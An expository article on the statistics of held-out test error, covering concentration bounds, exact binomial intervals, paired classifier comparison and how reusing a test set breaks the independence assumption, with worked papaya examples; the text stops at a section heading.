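# Held-out test error: its statistical guarantees and why they fail when a classifier depends on the test data

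## What a test set measures and what independence means

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or an e-mail, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "spam". In machine learning, a training algorithm produces the classifier from examples that are already correctly labelled, so developers do not write its rules by hand. To estimate how often the classifier will err on new inputs, developers usually keep some labelled examples out of training, run the finished classifier on them and count the mistakes. These examples are the test set, or holdout set, and the fraction of mistakes is the test error. Researchers use this number to compare methods, and competitions use it to award prizes. A short argument from probability theory justifies trusting it if the classifier does not depend on the test data. Ordinary practice often breaks this condition.

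### Test error and population error

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) uses papayas as its running example. A learner tastes some papayas, records the colour, softness and taste of each, and must find a rule, called a classifier, that predicts taste from colour and softness. A very crude classifier uses only softness, on a scale from 0 to 10, and predicts "tasty" at 5 or above. The test set is ten papayas that played no part in choosing this rule.

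| Papaya | Softness | Taste | Prediction | 0-1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | tasty | tasty | 0 |
| 2 | 3.1 | not tasty | not tasty | 0 |
| 3 | 6.4 | tasty | tasty | 0 |
| 4 | 9.0 | not tasty | tasty | 1 |
| 5 | 2.3 | not tasty | not tasty | 0 |
| 6 | 5.5 | tasty | tasty | 0 |
| 7 | 4.6 | tasty | not tasty | 1 |
| 8 | 8.1 | tasty | tasty | 0 |
| 9 | 1.4 | not tasty | not tasty | 0 |
| 10 | 9.7 | not tasty | tasty | 1 |

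The last column holds the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The rule misses two overripe fruits and one that is good in spite of being firm. Three mistakes in ten give a test error of 0.3. In general, for a classifier $f$ and a test set $S$ of $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is the input and $y_i$ its true label,

$$\hat\varepsilon_S(f) = \frac{\mathbf{1}[f(x_1) \neq y_1] + \cdots + \mathbf{1}[f(x_n) \neq y_n]}{n},$$

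where the term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not.

Nobody needs a prediction for those ten papayas, since someone has already eaten them. The quantity of interest is the population error, the probability that the classifier errs on a new example from the population $P$ of all the papayas it might meet:

$$\varepsilon(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}[f(x) \neq y].$$

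No one can observe the population error directly. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, compares it with the average height of a large population, which we can only estimate unless we measure everyone. The test error is likewise a sample average used to estimate a population average.

Test error can differ from population error by chance. Suppose the softness rule errs on one papaya in five, so its population error is 0.2. Only about 30% of test sets of ten papayas will then contain exactly two mistakes. Roughly one in ten will contain none, and nearly a third will contain three or more, as the one in the table does. But each loss has an expected value of 0.2, so the average of the ten losses does too, which makes the test error an unbiased estimate of the population error. The estimate varies less with larger test sets, and Hoeffding's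 inequality bounds how quickly the probability of a large deviation falls as the test set grows.

All of this depends on how the ten papayas were chosen. The standard assumption is that they are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.): each comes from the same population, and no draw influences another. If all ten came from one tree, they would resemble each other, and the test error would vary much more than the figures above suggest, because ten similar fruits carry less information than ten unrelated ones. If they all came from a shop that throws out overripe fruit, the test error would tend to be too low, since the softness rule does badly on overripe papayas. The assumption is strong, and real data often fit it poorly. Dive into Deep Learning's earlier chapter *Generalization* nevertheless treats some assumption of this sort as unavoidable, because without one we would have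 no reason to use data from one source to make predictions about another.

### Why the training error cannot serve

It would save a good deal of trouble to count mistakes on the training examples instead, and spend every labelled example on training. The trouble with this is easiest to see in an extreme case. Ben-David (2024) gives the standard one in a set of lecture slides. Given training examples $(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_m, y_m)$, define

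$$h(x) = \begin{cases} y_i & \text{if } x = x_i \text{ for some } i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This classifier is a lookup table. It returns the stored label for any input in the table and the label 0 for everything else, so its error on the training examples is zero, provided no input occurs twice with different labels. Trained on the ten papayas above, with 0 standing for "not tasty", it labels all ten correctly, which the softness rule does not. But a new papaya with a softness of 6.8 isn't in the table, so the classifier labels it "not tasty", as it will practically every new papaya. If half of all papayas are tasty, its population error is 0.5, no better than a coin toss.

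The textbook illustrates the same case with two students preparing for an exam. One memorizes the answers to previous years' questions, and the other has a poor memory but is good at spotting patterns. If the exam reuses old questions, the memorizer scores 100% and the other student 90%. On new questions, the other student may well still score 90%, while the memorizer may be unable to answer any.

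Modern neural networks can fit their training data almost as well as the lookup table does. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained models on the same data they scored them on, to see how high a score could go. Across eight architectures for each benchmark, accuracy was exactly 100% on two image benchmarks and between 98.9% and 100% on three language tasks. A perfect score of this kind is compatible with a good classifier as well as a useless one, because large networks often do well on new data even after fitting their training data completely.

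The argument for the test error fixes a single classifier $f$ and then averages over the examples one might have drawn. It fails for the lookup table because the table depends on the sample. A different sample of papayas produces a different table, and each table is right about the sample that produced it. The expected loss on a training example is therefore zero whatever the population error is, so we can't assume that each loss has expected value $\varepsilon(f)$, which the argument needs to conclude that the average does too.

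### Training, validation and test sets

In most projects, developers must choose values that the training algorithm does not set, such as the size of the network, how long to train it, and the step size at each update. These settings are called hyperparameters. Developers usually train one model for each of several settings and keep the one that performs best on labelled examples outside the training set. These examples make up the validation set, also called the development set.

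However, the validation error of the selected classifier is no longer an unbiased estimate of its population error. Suppose 1,000 classifiers all guess at random between two labels, and the validation set has ten examples. The chance that at least one classifier gets all ten right is about 62%. Choosing that one gives a validation error of 0 and a population error of 0.5. The gap comes from the search, not from training. With more examples and fewer candidates the gap is much smaller, but the validation error of the selected classifier still tends to be too low. This is why the data are divided into a training set to fit the models, a validation set to choose among them, and a test set to measure the chosen one.

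The names "validation set" and "test set" do not always match how the data are used. The textbook acknowledges that the data it calls test data in its own experiments are, strictly speaking, validation data. Fregonara and colleagues found the same mislabelling in well-known research code. The organisers of the image benchmark ImageNet withheld the official test labels, so researchers report results on its validation set instead, and the published implementations of three well-known image models (DeiT, BEiT and MAE) print the word "test" beside validation results. Whether a set of examples is a test set depends on what the developers did with it before they reported the score.

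### The independence assumption

Let $T$ be the training set, $V$ the validation set, and $U$ everything else that goes into a classifier, such as random seeds, the designer's experience, and ideas from other people's papers. A procedure $A$, partly automatic and partly human, turns these into a classifier $f = A(T, V, U)$. The independence assumption is that the test set $S$ is statistically independent of $T$, $V$ and $U$ taken together. If it holds, then whatever $f$ the procedure produces, $S$ is still an i.i.d. sample from the population, just as if $f$ had existed before anyone collected $S$. Such an $f$ is called a fixed classifier.

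The assumption puts no limit on $A$, so the classifier may depend on the training data in any way. It may have billions of parameters, it may have memorized every training example, and its designers may have no idea why it works. As Hardt (2025) writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, "Anything goes on the training set". The test error is valid even for the lookup table. On a large enough test set, it will be close to 0.5, revealing that the table does not generalize. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues attribute the validity of the estimate to the predictor's independence from the holdout data.

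Independence between the classifier and the whole test set is a different requirement from i.i.d. sampling, which concerns how the test examples relate to one another and to the population. A careful random sample satisfies the i.i.d. assumption, but it does not keep the classifier independent of the test set once someone uses the sample for design decisions.

Independence is a property of the procedure that produced a classifier, so inspecting the classifier cannot show whether it holds. Suppose two teams arrive at the same softness rule, one by thinking about fruit and the other by trying hundreds of rules on the ten test papayas. The rule makes the same three mistakes for both teams, but only the first team can attach a guarantee to the test error of 0.3, because the guarantee concerns how often a procedure would mislead its users over all the test sets they might have drawn.

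### Three ways to lose it

The most direct way to break independence is to let test examples into the training data, which is known as contamination. Many current models are trained on enormous web crawls. According to an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, evaluators then neither know nor control what is in a model's training data.

Training several classifiers on clean data and reporting the one with the lowest test error also makes the reported classifier depend on the test data. This is the same problem as the 1,000 guessers, with the test set in place of the validation set. *Clever Methods of Overfitting*, a list of common malpractices, lists it as "parameter tweak overfitting".

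The least obvious way for a classifier to become dependent on the test set is through earlier test results. If a developer tests one model, uses the score to come up with a second, and tests that on the same examples, the second model depends on the test set even if it was never trained on a test example. Theorists call this adaptive reuse, and they call the resulting gap between test error and population error adaptive overfitting. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) stresses that the problem persists even if the test set stays hidden and developers see only scores.

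### Dependence and distribution shift

A classifier can also perform worse in use than it did on the test set even if it is independent of the test data. The digit images released by NIST, the US standards institute, are an example. According to *Datasets*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, the training images showed the handwriting of two thousand Census Bureau employees, and the test images showed that of five hundred high school students. The independence assumption can hold here, and the test error is then a sound estimate of how often the classifier misreads high school students' digits. It is not a sound estimate of how often the classifier would misread census forms, because a different population fills them in. This difference between the population tested and the population of interest is called distribution shift.

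Write $P$ for the population behind the test set and $Q$ for the one the classifier meets in use. The disappointment then splits into two parts:

$$\varepsilon_Q(f) - \hat\varepsilon_S(f) = \big[\varepsilon_Q(f) - \varepsilon_P(f)\big] + \big[\varepsilon_P(f) - \hat\varepsilon_S(f)\big].$$

The difference $\varepsilon_Q(f) - \varepsilon_P(f)$ is the effect of the shift, and careful use of the test set cannot reduce it. The difference $\varepsilon_P(f) - \hat\varepsilon_S(f)$ combines random sampling error with any error added by dependence. Measuring it requires a fresh sample from $P$, which is hard to obtain. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks using the original procedure, every model did worse on the new images, by a margin equal to about five years of progress. The textbook chapter attributes the drop to a slight difference in the population, despite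 the researchers' care. A lower score on new data is therefore not by itself evidence of overfitting to the old test set.

A test error can still be accurate after independence is lost, but its statistical guarantee no longer applies. A developer who picks the better of two classifiers on 10,000 test examples has broken the independence assumption, but has probably distorted the estimate by only a fraction of a percentage point. Three kinds of evidence help judge the size of the distortion. Proofs establish how large the gap between test error and true error can grow in the worst case, when a developer exploits every score. In controlled experiments, researchers deliberately tune models on test data and measure the gain. Public benchmarks and competitions provide a record of thousands of people tuning against the same test sets for years. These sources do not agree. Allouah and Duchi, who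 prove worst-case results themselves, describe the experience with real benchmarks as often more reassuring than the theory.

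## Proofs for a classifier fixed in advance

If a classifier does not depend on the test data, a proof about a page long bounds how far its test error is likely to be from its population error. The proof makes no other assumption about the classifier. Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) describes this as a protocol between a learner and a verifier. The learner commits to a classifier without knowledge of the test examples. The verifier then draws the examples, counts the errors and computes a bound on the population error.

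### The test error as an average of coin flips

Let $Z_i = \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) \neq y_i]$ be the loss of a fixed classifier $f$ on the $i$-th test example. That example is a random draw from the population, so $Z_i$ equals 1 with probability $\varepsilon(f)$ and 0 otherwise, which gives $\mathbb{E}[Z_i] = \varepsilon(f)$. The test error is the average of $n$ such losses, so its expected value is also $\varepsilon(f)$, and it is therefore unbiased. Seldin (2025) explains in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* that replacing a test example with a new one from the same population does not change $f$, so it cannot change the expected loss.

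A coin flip with probability $\varepsilon$ has variance $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, which peaks at 0.25 when $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Variances of independent variables add, so the average of $n$ losses has variance $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)/n$. Its standard deviation, roughly the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{n}} \;\le\; \frac{0.5}{\sqrt n}.$$

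The standard deviation is 0.13 for ten papayas and a population error of 0.2. For 10,000 examples it is at most 0.005, or half a percentage point, whatever the population error. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many examples, and, as Dive into Deep Learning points out, reducing it a hundredfold takes 10,000 times as many.

The variance alone gives only a weak guarantee. Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of a deviation of $t$ or more to the variance divided by $t^2$. It requires 50,000 examples to guarantee with 95% confidence that the test error is within one percentage point of the population error. A much stronger guarantee is possible because the losses are independent and lie between 0 and 1.

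### Hoeffding's inequality

The statistician Wassily Hoeffding published that result in 1963. For a fixed classifier, a test set of $n$ independent examples and any $t > 0$,

$$\Pr\big(|\hat\varepsilon_S(f) - \varepsilon(f)| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

The proof here follows Seldin's, slightly shortened because the losses are only ever 0 or 1. Write $\varepsilon$ for $\varepsilon(f)$, and begin with the case where the test error is too high by at least $t$. The exponential function is increasing, so for any $\lambda > 0$ this event is the same as

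$$e^{\lambda\sum_i (Z_i-\varepsilon)} \ge e^{\lambda n t}.$$

Markov's inequality limits the probability that a non-negative variable reaches a value $c$ to its expected value divided by $c$. Applied to the exponential, it gives

$$\Pr(\hat\varepsilon_S - \varepsilon \ge t) \le e^{-\lambda n t}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{i=1}^n e^{\lambda(Z_i-\varepsilon)}\Big].$$

Now the independence of the losses comes in. The expectation of a product of independent variables is the product of their expectations, so

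$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{i=1}^n e^{\lambda(Z_i-\varepsilon)}\Big] = \prod_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda(Z_i-\varepsilon)}\big],$$

and it is enough to deal with one example at a time.

For a single example the proof relies on the fact that the expected loss equals the population error. Since $Z_i$ is 1 with probability $\varepsilon$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda(Z_i-\varepsilon)}\big] = (1-\varepsilon)e^{-\lambda\varepsilon} + \varepsilon e^{\lambda(1-\varepsilon)} = e^{\varphi(\lambda)}, \qquad \varphi(\lambda) = -\lambda\varepsilon + \ln(1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon e^{\lambda}).$$

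The function $\varphi$ is zero at $\lambda = 0$, and so is its slope, which equals $\mathbb{E}[Z_i]-\varepsilon$ there. The second derivative of $\varphi$ has the form $q(1-q)$ for some $q$ between 0 and 1, so it never exceeds 1/4. By Taylor's theorem, $\varphi(\lambda)$ is then at most $\lambda^2/8$. This bound is called Hoeffding's lemma.

Multiplying the $n$ factors together leaves

$$\Pr(\hat\varepsilon_S - \varepsilon \ge t) \le e^{n\lambda^2/8 - n\lambda t}.$$

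This inequality holds for every positive $\lambda$, and its right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = 4t$, where it equals $e^{-2nt^2}$. The same argument with $1-Z_i$ in place of $Z_i$ bounds the probability that the test error is too low by at least $t$. The union bound adds the two probabilities, which gives the factor 2.

The result no longer holds if either of the two steps that use independence fails. The lookup table of the previous section has an expected loss of 0, not $\varepsilon$, on its own training papayas, so the slope of $\varphi$ at zero is not zero. The factorization fails if the ten test papayas are really ten records of the same fruit. Each loss still has expected value $\varepsilon$, but the test error can only be 0 or 1, and adding more records of that fruit does not bring it closer to $\varepsilon$.

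Both steps can fail when the classifier $f$ depends on the test set, even if the examples are independent. Each loss depends on $f$, which depends on all the examples, so the losses are no longer independent. In *Adaptive Data Analysis via DP*, Nikolov and Lucas (2018) raise both concerns about questions that an analyst chooses using earlier answers from the same data.

Seldin cites another result of Hoeffding's, which shows that the inequality also holds for a random sample drawn without replacement from a finite collection. Those draws are not quite independent, but the dependence helps. If the early draws are unusually hard, the remaining examples are easier on average, so later draws tend to bring the estimate back toward the error on the whole collection. A company that labels a random 10,000 of the million e-mails in its archive can therefore use the same bound for its classifier's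 error on the archive, and the bound does not depend on the archive's size.

A 95% interval contains the population error for at least 95% of possible test sets, but we can't tell from a particular test set whether its interval is one that doesn't. Seldin points out that a fair coin can come up heads 1,000 times in a row, and that someone who sees this without knowing the coin is fair can do nothing about it.

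### How many examples a given precision takes

Setting $2e^{-2nt^2}$ equal to a permitted failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}.$$

For $t = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 18,400 examples. A user who needs only an upper bound on the true error can drop the factor 2 and use $\ln(1/\delta)/(2t^2)$, about 15,000.

A common alternative is the normal approximation. By the central limit theorem, the test error is approximately normally distributed when $n$ is large, so it falls within 1.96 standard deviations of the true error about 95% of the time. Its standard deviation is at most $0.5/\sqrt n$, so setting $1.96 \times 0.5/\sqrt n = 0.01$ shows that about 9,600 examples are enough for a margin of 0.01.

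| Examples needed for one percentage point at 95% confidence | Error in one direction | Error in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 6,764 | 9,604 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 14,979 | 18,445 |

Dive into Deep Learning calculates that the normal approximation requires 10,000 examples (rounding 1.96 up to 2) and Hoeffding's inequality requires 15,000, and concludes that the two methods roughly agree. But the first figure allows for errors in either direction, and the second for errors in only one. When both allow for the same directions of error, Hoeffding's inequality requires about twice as many examples as the normal approximation.

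Most of this difference comes from Markov's inequality. Suppose the deviation $t$ is $z$ times the largest possible standard deviation, $0.5/\sqrt n$. Hoeffding's bound is then $2e^{-z^2/2}$, which is 27% for $z = 2$, while the probability under a normal distribution is 4.6%. The bound has the right exponent but lacks a factor that shrinks as $z$ grows. Bentkus (2004) writes in *On Hoeffding's inequalities* that Hoeffding's results stood unimproved until 1995, when Michel Talagrand added some of the missing factors.

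The normal approximation is exact only in the limit of infinitely many examples, so the figure of 9,600 is not a proven guarantee. Computing the binomial distribution of the number of errors directly gives a guarantee that is valid for every $n$, and at an observed error of 50% it takes about 9,700 examples. A valid guarantee therefore needs only about 100 more examples than the approximation. Nearly all of the 8,800 extra examples that Hoeffding's inequality requires come from using a short formula instead of the exact distribution.

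The normal approximation requires the most examples when the population error is 50%. At a population error of 5%, it requires about 1,800, while Hoeffding's inequality still requires 18,445 because its formula does not depend on the error rate.

### Sharper bounds when errors are rare

The softness rule made three mistakes on ten papayas. Hoeffding's inequality turns this into a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.73, although no error rate can be negative. The exact method starts from the number of errors $K$, which for a fixed classifier with population error $p$ has a binomial distribution:

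$$\Pr(K \le k) = \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j}.$$

Langford's test set bound inverts this formula. After $k$ observed errors, the upper limit is the largest $p$ for which $k$ or fewer errors would have probability at least $\delta$. This limit is below the true error rate only when $k$ is so small that $k$ or fewer errors had probability less than $\delta$, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. The same reasoning applied to "$k$ or more errors" gives a lower limit. Allowing 2.5% for each tail gives the 95% interval that Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934. For the softness rule, this interval runs from 0.07 to 0.65. It is wide because only ten papayas were tested, but both ends are possible error rates.

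Langford gives the example of a weather classifier that always predicts "not rain" and is wrong on 38 of 100 days. At 90% confidence, the square-root formula gives an interval from 0.26 to 0.50, and the exact calculation gives one from 0.30 to 0.47. Langford calls the exact bound "essentially, perfectly tight". *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) notes that tightening it requires further assumptions about the population, and *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) recommends using the exact binomial bound whenever the loss is either 0 or 1.

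The case of zero observed errors shows best why this matters. A classifier with population error $p$ makes no mistake on $n$ examples with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. Setting $e^{-pn} = \delta$ gives the upper limit

$$p \le \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

If a classifier makes no errors on $n$ test examples, its population error is at most $3/n$ at 95% confidence. This is called the "rule of three", and the 3 approximates $\ln 20$. After 300 examples without an error, the limit is 1%, while the one-sided Hoeffding bound for the same data is 7.1%.

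The normal approximation is worse here. Many people estimate the variance from the test set and report the mean error plus or minus two standard deviations. With no errors, the estimated variance is zero, so the interval has zero width and the classifier appears to be provably perfect. Langford trained decision trees on small public datasets and plotted these intervals beside the exact ones. Some normal intervals extended below 0 or above 1, and some had zero width. Langford considers the two-standard-deviation method a relic of a time when computing power was scarce.

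Between the exact interval and Hoeffding's lies the Chernoff-KL bound. Its proof is the same as Hoeffding's up to the function $\varphi$, but it chooses the best $\lambda$ for $\varphi$ itself and never replaces it by the cruder $\lambda^2/8$. The result involves the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two coins with probabilities $a$ and $b$, a measure of how easily flips of one could pass for flips of the other:

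$$\mathrm{kl}(a\,\|\,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the population error is below every value $p > \hat\varepsilon_S$ for which $\mathrm{kl}(\hat\varepsilon_S\,\|\,p)$ exceeds $\ln(1/\delta)/n$. Binary search finds the limit. Since $\mathrm{kl}(a\,\|\,b)$ is always at least $2(a-b)^2$, the bound is never worse than Hoeffding's. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) estimates that the interval is about $\sqrt{4\hat\varepsilon(1-\hat\varepsilon)}$ times as wide as Hoeffding's, where $\hat\varepsilon$ is the observed error. This factor is 0.44 at 5% error and 1 at 50% error, where there is no gain.

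Seldin also derives a looser version that needs no search:

$$\varepsilon \le \hat\varepsilon_S + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon_S\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

As the test error approaches zero, the uncertainty falls in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, so verifying that failures are rare takes fewer samples. In *Understanding Understanding* (2024), the task is to verify that a system almost never gives a ridiculous answer. A test based on Chernoff's bound needs fewer than 10,000 samples for this, whereas Hoeffding's inequality is extremely loose at rates so close to zero.

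Suppose a classifier makes 500 errors on 10,000 test examples, a test error of 5%. The four methods then give these 95% intervals:

| Method | Lower limit | Upper limit | Width in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 3.64% | 6.36% | 2.72 |
| Chernoff-KL | 4.43% | 5.61% | 1.18 |
| Exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) | 4.58% | 5.45% | 0.86 |
| Normal approximation | 4.57% | 5.43% | 0.85 |

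The normal approximation works well with 500 errors but fails with only a few or none. The exact interval is hardly wider and works in both cases, so there is little reason to use anything else to report a single test error. The Chernoff-KL bound is still useful in proofs, where a formula is easier to handle than a binomial sum. It also covers losses that can take fractional values between 0 and 1, such as partial credit for an answer, which the binomial distribution doesn't describe.

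### Comparing two classifiers on the same examples

People usually want to know which of two classifiers is better. Suppose classifier A makes 500 errors on 10,000 examples and classifier B makes 450 on the same examples. The exact intervals are 4.58% to 5.45% for A and 4.10% to 4.92% for B. Although these overlap, the test results may still be enough to show which classifier is better.

The overlap criterion would be too strict even if A and B had been tested on separate test sets. The two intervals do not overlap only if the test errors differ by more than the sum of the half-widths, here about 0.84 percentage points. Chance errors in independent estimates partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the difference is $\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}$, where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations of the two test errors. A difference of 0.59 points would therefore be enough to distinguish A from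 B, but the observed difference is only 0.5 points.

Both classifiers met the same examples, however, and this changes the calculation. Suppose a count of who was right on which example looks like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 9,450 | 50 |
| A wrong | 100 | 400 |

The 400 examples that both classifiers get wrong don't affect the difference between the test errors of A and B. If the test set happened to contain more such examples, both errors would rise by the same amount. The difference depends only on the 150 examples that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong.

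Let $D_i$ be A's loss minus B's loss on example $i$, so that $D_i$ is 1, 0 or −1. Its average is 0.005, and the standard deviation of that average is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{\frac{100+50}{n} - 0.005^2} \approx 0.0012.$$

The 95% interval for the difference therefore runs from 0.26 to 0.74 percentage points, which excludes zero. McNemar's exact test leads to the same conclusion. If A and B had the same population error, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and 150 fair coin flips split 100 to 50 or more unevenly only about once in 18,000 attempts.

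The same totals would lead to the opposite conclusion if A and B had no errors in common. There would then be 950 disagreements, and the interval for the difference would run from −0.10 to 1.10 points, which includes zero. Readers can't distinguish these cases if a results table gives only the two error rates. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a paper on the statistics of language-model tests, therefore recommends publishing the pairwise differences, their standard errors and the correlation between the models' scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in past experience, paired analysis can be several times more powerful than comparing averages.

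Hoeffding's inequality is too loose to be useful for the paired difference, because the values $D_i$ range over an interval of length 2, which doubles the margin to 2.7 points either way. Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance into account, gives a much smaller margin because $D_i$ is nearly always zero. If the population variance is no larger than the one in the table, the margin is about 0.35 points, so even this conservative bound separates A from B. These calculations assume that nobody used the test set to design or choose either classifier.

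### What the guarantee does not cover

Langford writes that the independent draw of the examples is the only unverifiable assumption in the theory. Clustered or duplicated examples violate it. Suppose a test set consists of ten photographs of each of 1,000 papayas, and the classifier gets either all ten photographs of a fruit right or all ten wrong. The file has 10,000 rows but only 1,000 independent results. At 5% test error, the correct exact interval is about 2.8 points wide, not the 0.86 points obtained by treating the rows as independent. In general, if examples come in groups of $m$ and the losses within a group have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the test error grows by the factor $1+(m-1)\rho$. The estimate is still unbiased, since each loss on its own has the right expected value. But the factorization in Hoeffding's proof fails, so the usual interval has the wrong width.

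Such groups are common. Successive days of weather resemble each other, and Langford accepts independence only as a reasonable approximation for well-separated days. Tests of language models often contain several paraphrases of one question, or several answers from the same model to one question. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for these calculations, standard errors that account for repeated sampling of the same item can be more than three times the usual ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. That paper resamples whole questions, with all their paraphrases, to estimate uncertainty.

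Wrong labels do not violate any assumption of the proof, which makes them easier to overlook. The proof treats the label as part of the example, so the population error is the probability that the classifier disagrees with the recorded label, whether or not that label is correct. Suppose there are two classes, and the annotators pick the wrong one 3% of the time at random. A classifier that is wrong on 5% of inputs will then disagree with the recorded label on $0.05\times0.97 + 0.95\times0.03$, or 7.7%, of inputs. A larger test set narrows the interval around 7.7% rather than 5%. A classifier that has learned to reproduce the annotators' mistakes could even score better than one that is always right.

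An interval for the whole population also need not hold for each part of it. Suppose the 500 errors in 10,000 examples include 60 from a group of only 200 people. The error for that group is 30%, with an exact interval from about 24% to 37%, while the error for everyone else is 4.5%. A guarantee for the group requires an interval computed from the group's own examples, which is wide when there are only 200 of them. It also requires choosing the group in advance. If an analyst searches through many groups and reports the one with the worst result, the choice of group depends on the test data, and the reported error tends to be too high for the same reason that the lowest of many test errors tends to be too low.

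A larger test set does not protect against distribution shift. Seldin's example is a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter. A test set of a million newspaper sentences would estimate the error on newspaper text to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but it would not bound the error on tweets.

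## Proofs about a test set used more than once

If the classifier depends on the test set, two steps of Hoeffding's proof can fail, namely the factorization and the step that equates the expected loss with the population error. Theorists can repair the proof, but the margin of error then widens with how much the developer has learned from the test set, and in the worst case it becomes much wider.

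### How the two steps fail

Suppose half of all papayas are tasty, and take two crude classifiers, one that calls every papaya tasty and one that calls none tasty. Each has a population error of 0.5. A developer tests both on two papayas and keeps the one with fewer mistakes, or "all tasty" if they tie. Four test sets are possible, all equally likely:

| Taste of the two papayas | Classifier kept | Loss on papaya 1 | Loss on papaya 2 |
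|---|---|---|---|
| tasty, tasty | all tasty | 0 | 0 |
| tasty, not tasty | all tasty | 0 | 1 |
| not tasty, tasty | all tasty | 1 | 0 |
| not tasty, not tasty | none tasty | 0 | 0 |

The loss on papaya 1 is 1 in one case out of four, so its expected value is 0.25, but the classifier the developer keeps always has a population error of 0.5. The losses are also not independent. If they were, both would equal 1 with probability 1/16, but this never happens. With 10,000 papayas instead of two, the same choice between two classifiers gives an average test error of 49.6%, which is only 0.4 percentage points below the population error. The test error of a fixed classifier has no such bias.

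The test losses can also be dependent even when the test error is unbiased. Suppose a developer who has seen the test labels tosses a coin. On heads, the developer builds a lookup table with the right label for every test papaya, and on tails, a table with the wrong label for every one. Both tables label any new papaya "not tasty", so the population error is 0.5. Each test loss is 1 half the time, so its expected value is also 0.5, and the test error is unbiased. But the test error is always 0 or 1, however large the test set, because the same coin toss determines every loss.

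### Many classifiers fixed in advance

The simplest kind of reuse does not break the proof at all. A developer has $k$ classifiers, chose all of them before anyone looked at the test set, and now tests each one on the same $n$ examples. Hoeffding's inequality applies to each classifier separately. By the union bound, the probability that at least one test error is off by $t$ or more is at most the sum of the $k$ separate probabilities:

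$$\Pr\big(\text{some } j \text{ has } |\hat\varepsilon_S(f_j)-\varepsilon(f_j)| \ge t\big) \le 2k\,e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the margin

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

At 95% confidence this comes to:

| Classifiers fixed in advance | Margin with 10,000 examples | Examples needed for a margin of one point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 percentage points | 18,400 |
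| 1,000 | 2.3 percentage points | 53,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 percentage points | 87,500 |

The classifiers need not be independent, since the union bound holds for any events. The margin holds for all $k$ classifiers at once, so it also holds for whichever one the developer picks, by whatever rule. The required number of test examples depends on $k$ only through its logarithm. Testing a thousand times as many classifiers adds 6.9 to $\ln(2k/\delta)$, which requires about 34,500 more examples at a precision of one percentage point.

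The count must include the classifiers that the developer tested and discarded. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) note in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that the correction is easy if the set of tested classifiers is known and independent of the holdout set. A team that tests 1,000 models and reports one should use the margin for 1,000, but a reader who is told only about that one cannot know this.

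### The bias of reporting only the winner

If 1,000 classifiers label 10,000 test examples by independent coin flips, and the two possible labels are equally common, each classifier has an expected accuracy of 50%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The largest of 1,000 independent normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of these classifiers scores about 51.6%. The best of ten would score about 50.8%, and the best of a million about 52.4%.

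The margin for a single classifier gives the winner an interval from 50.3% to 53.0%, which excludes 50% and looks like evidence that the winner is better than chance. The margin for 1,000 classifiers gives an interval from 49.3% to 53.9%, which includes 50%. The bias would be smaller if the candidates made mostly the same mistakes, because their test errors would then rise and fall together.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on the public rankings of prediction competitions, prove that any method of estimating the lowest population error among $k$ classifiers from $n$ examples has, in the worst case, an error of at least order $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, even if all the classifiers are fixed in advance. They prove this by hiding one slightly better classifier among $k$ that are otherwise alike. Suppose that one of our 1,000 classifiers has a true accuracy of 51% and the others 50%.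 The best of the other 999 will still score about 51.6% on the test set, so the 51% classifier will usually not come first, and the data do not contain enough information to find it.

### Feedback and the tree of possible classifiers

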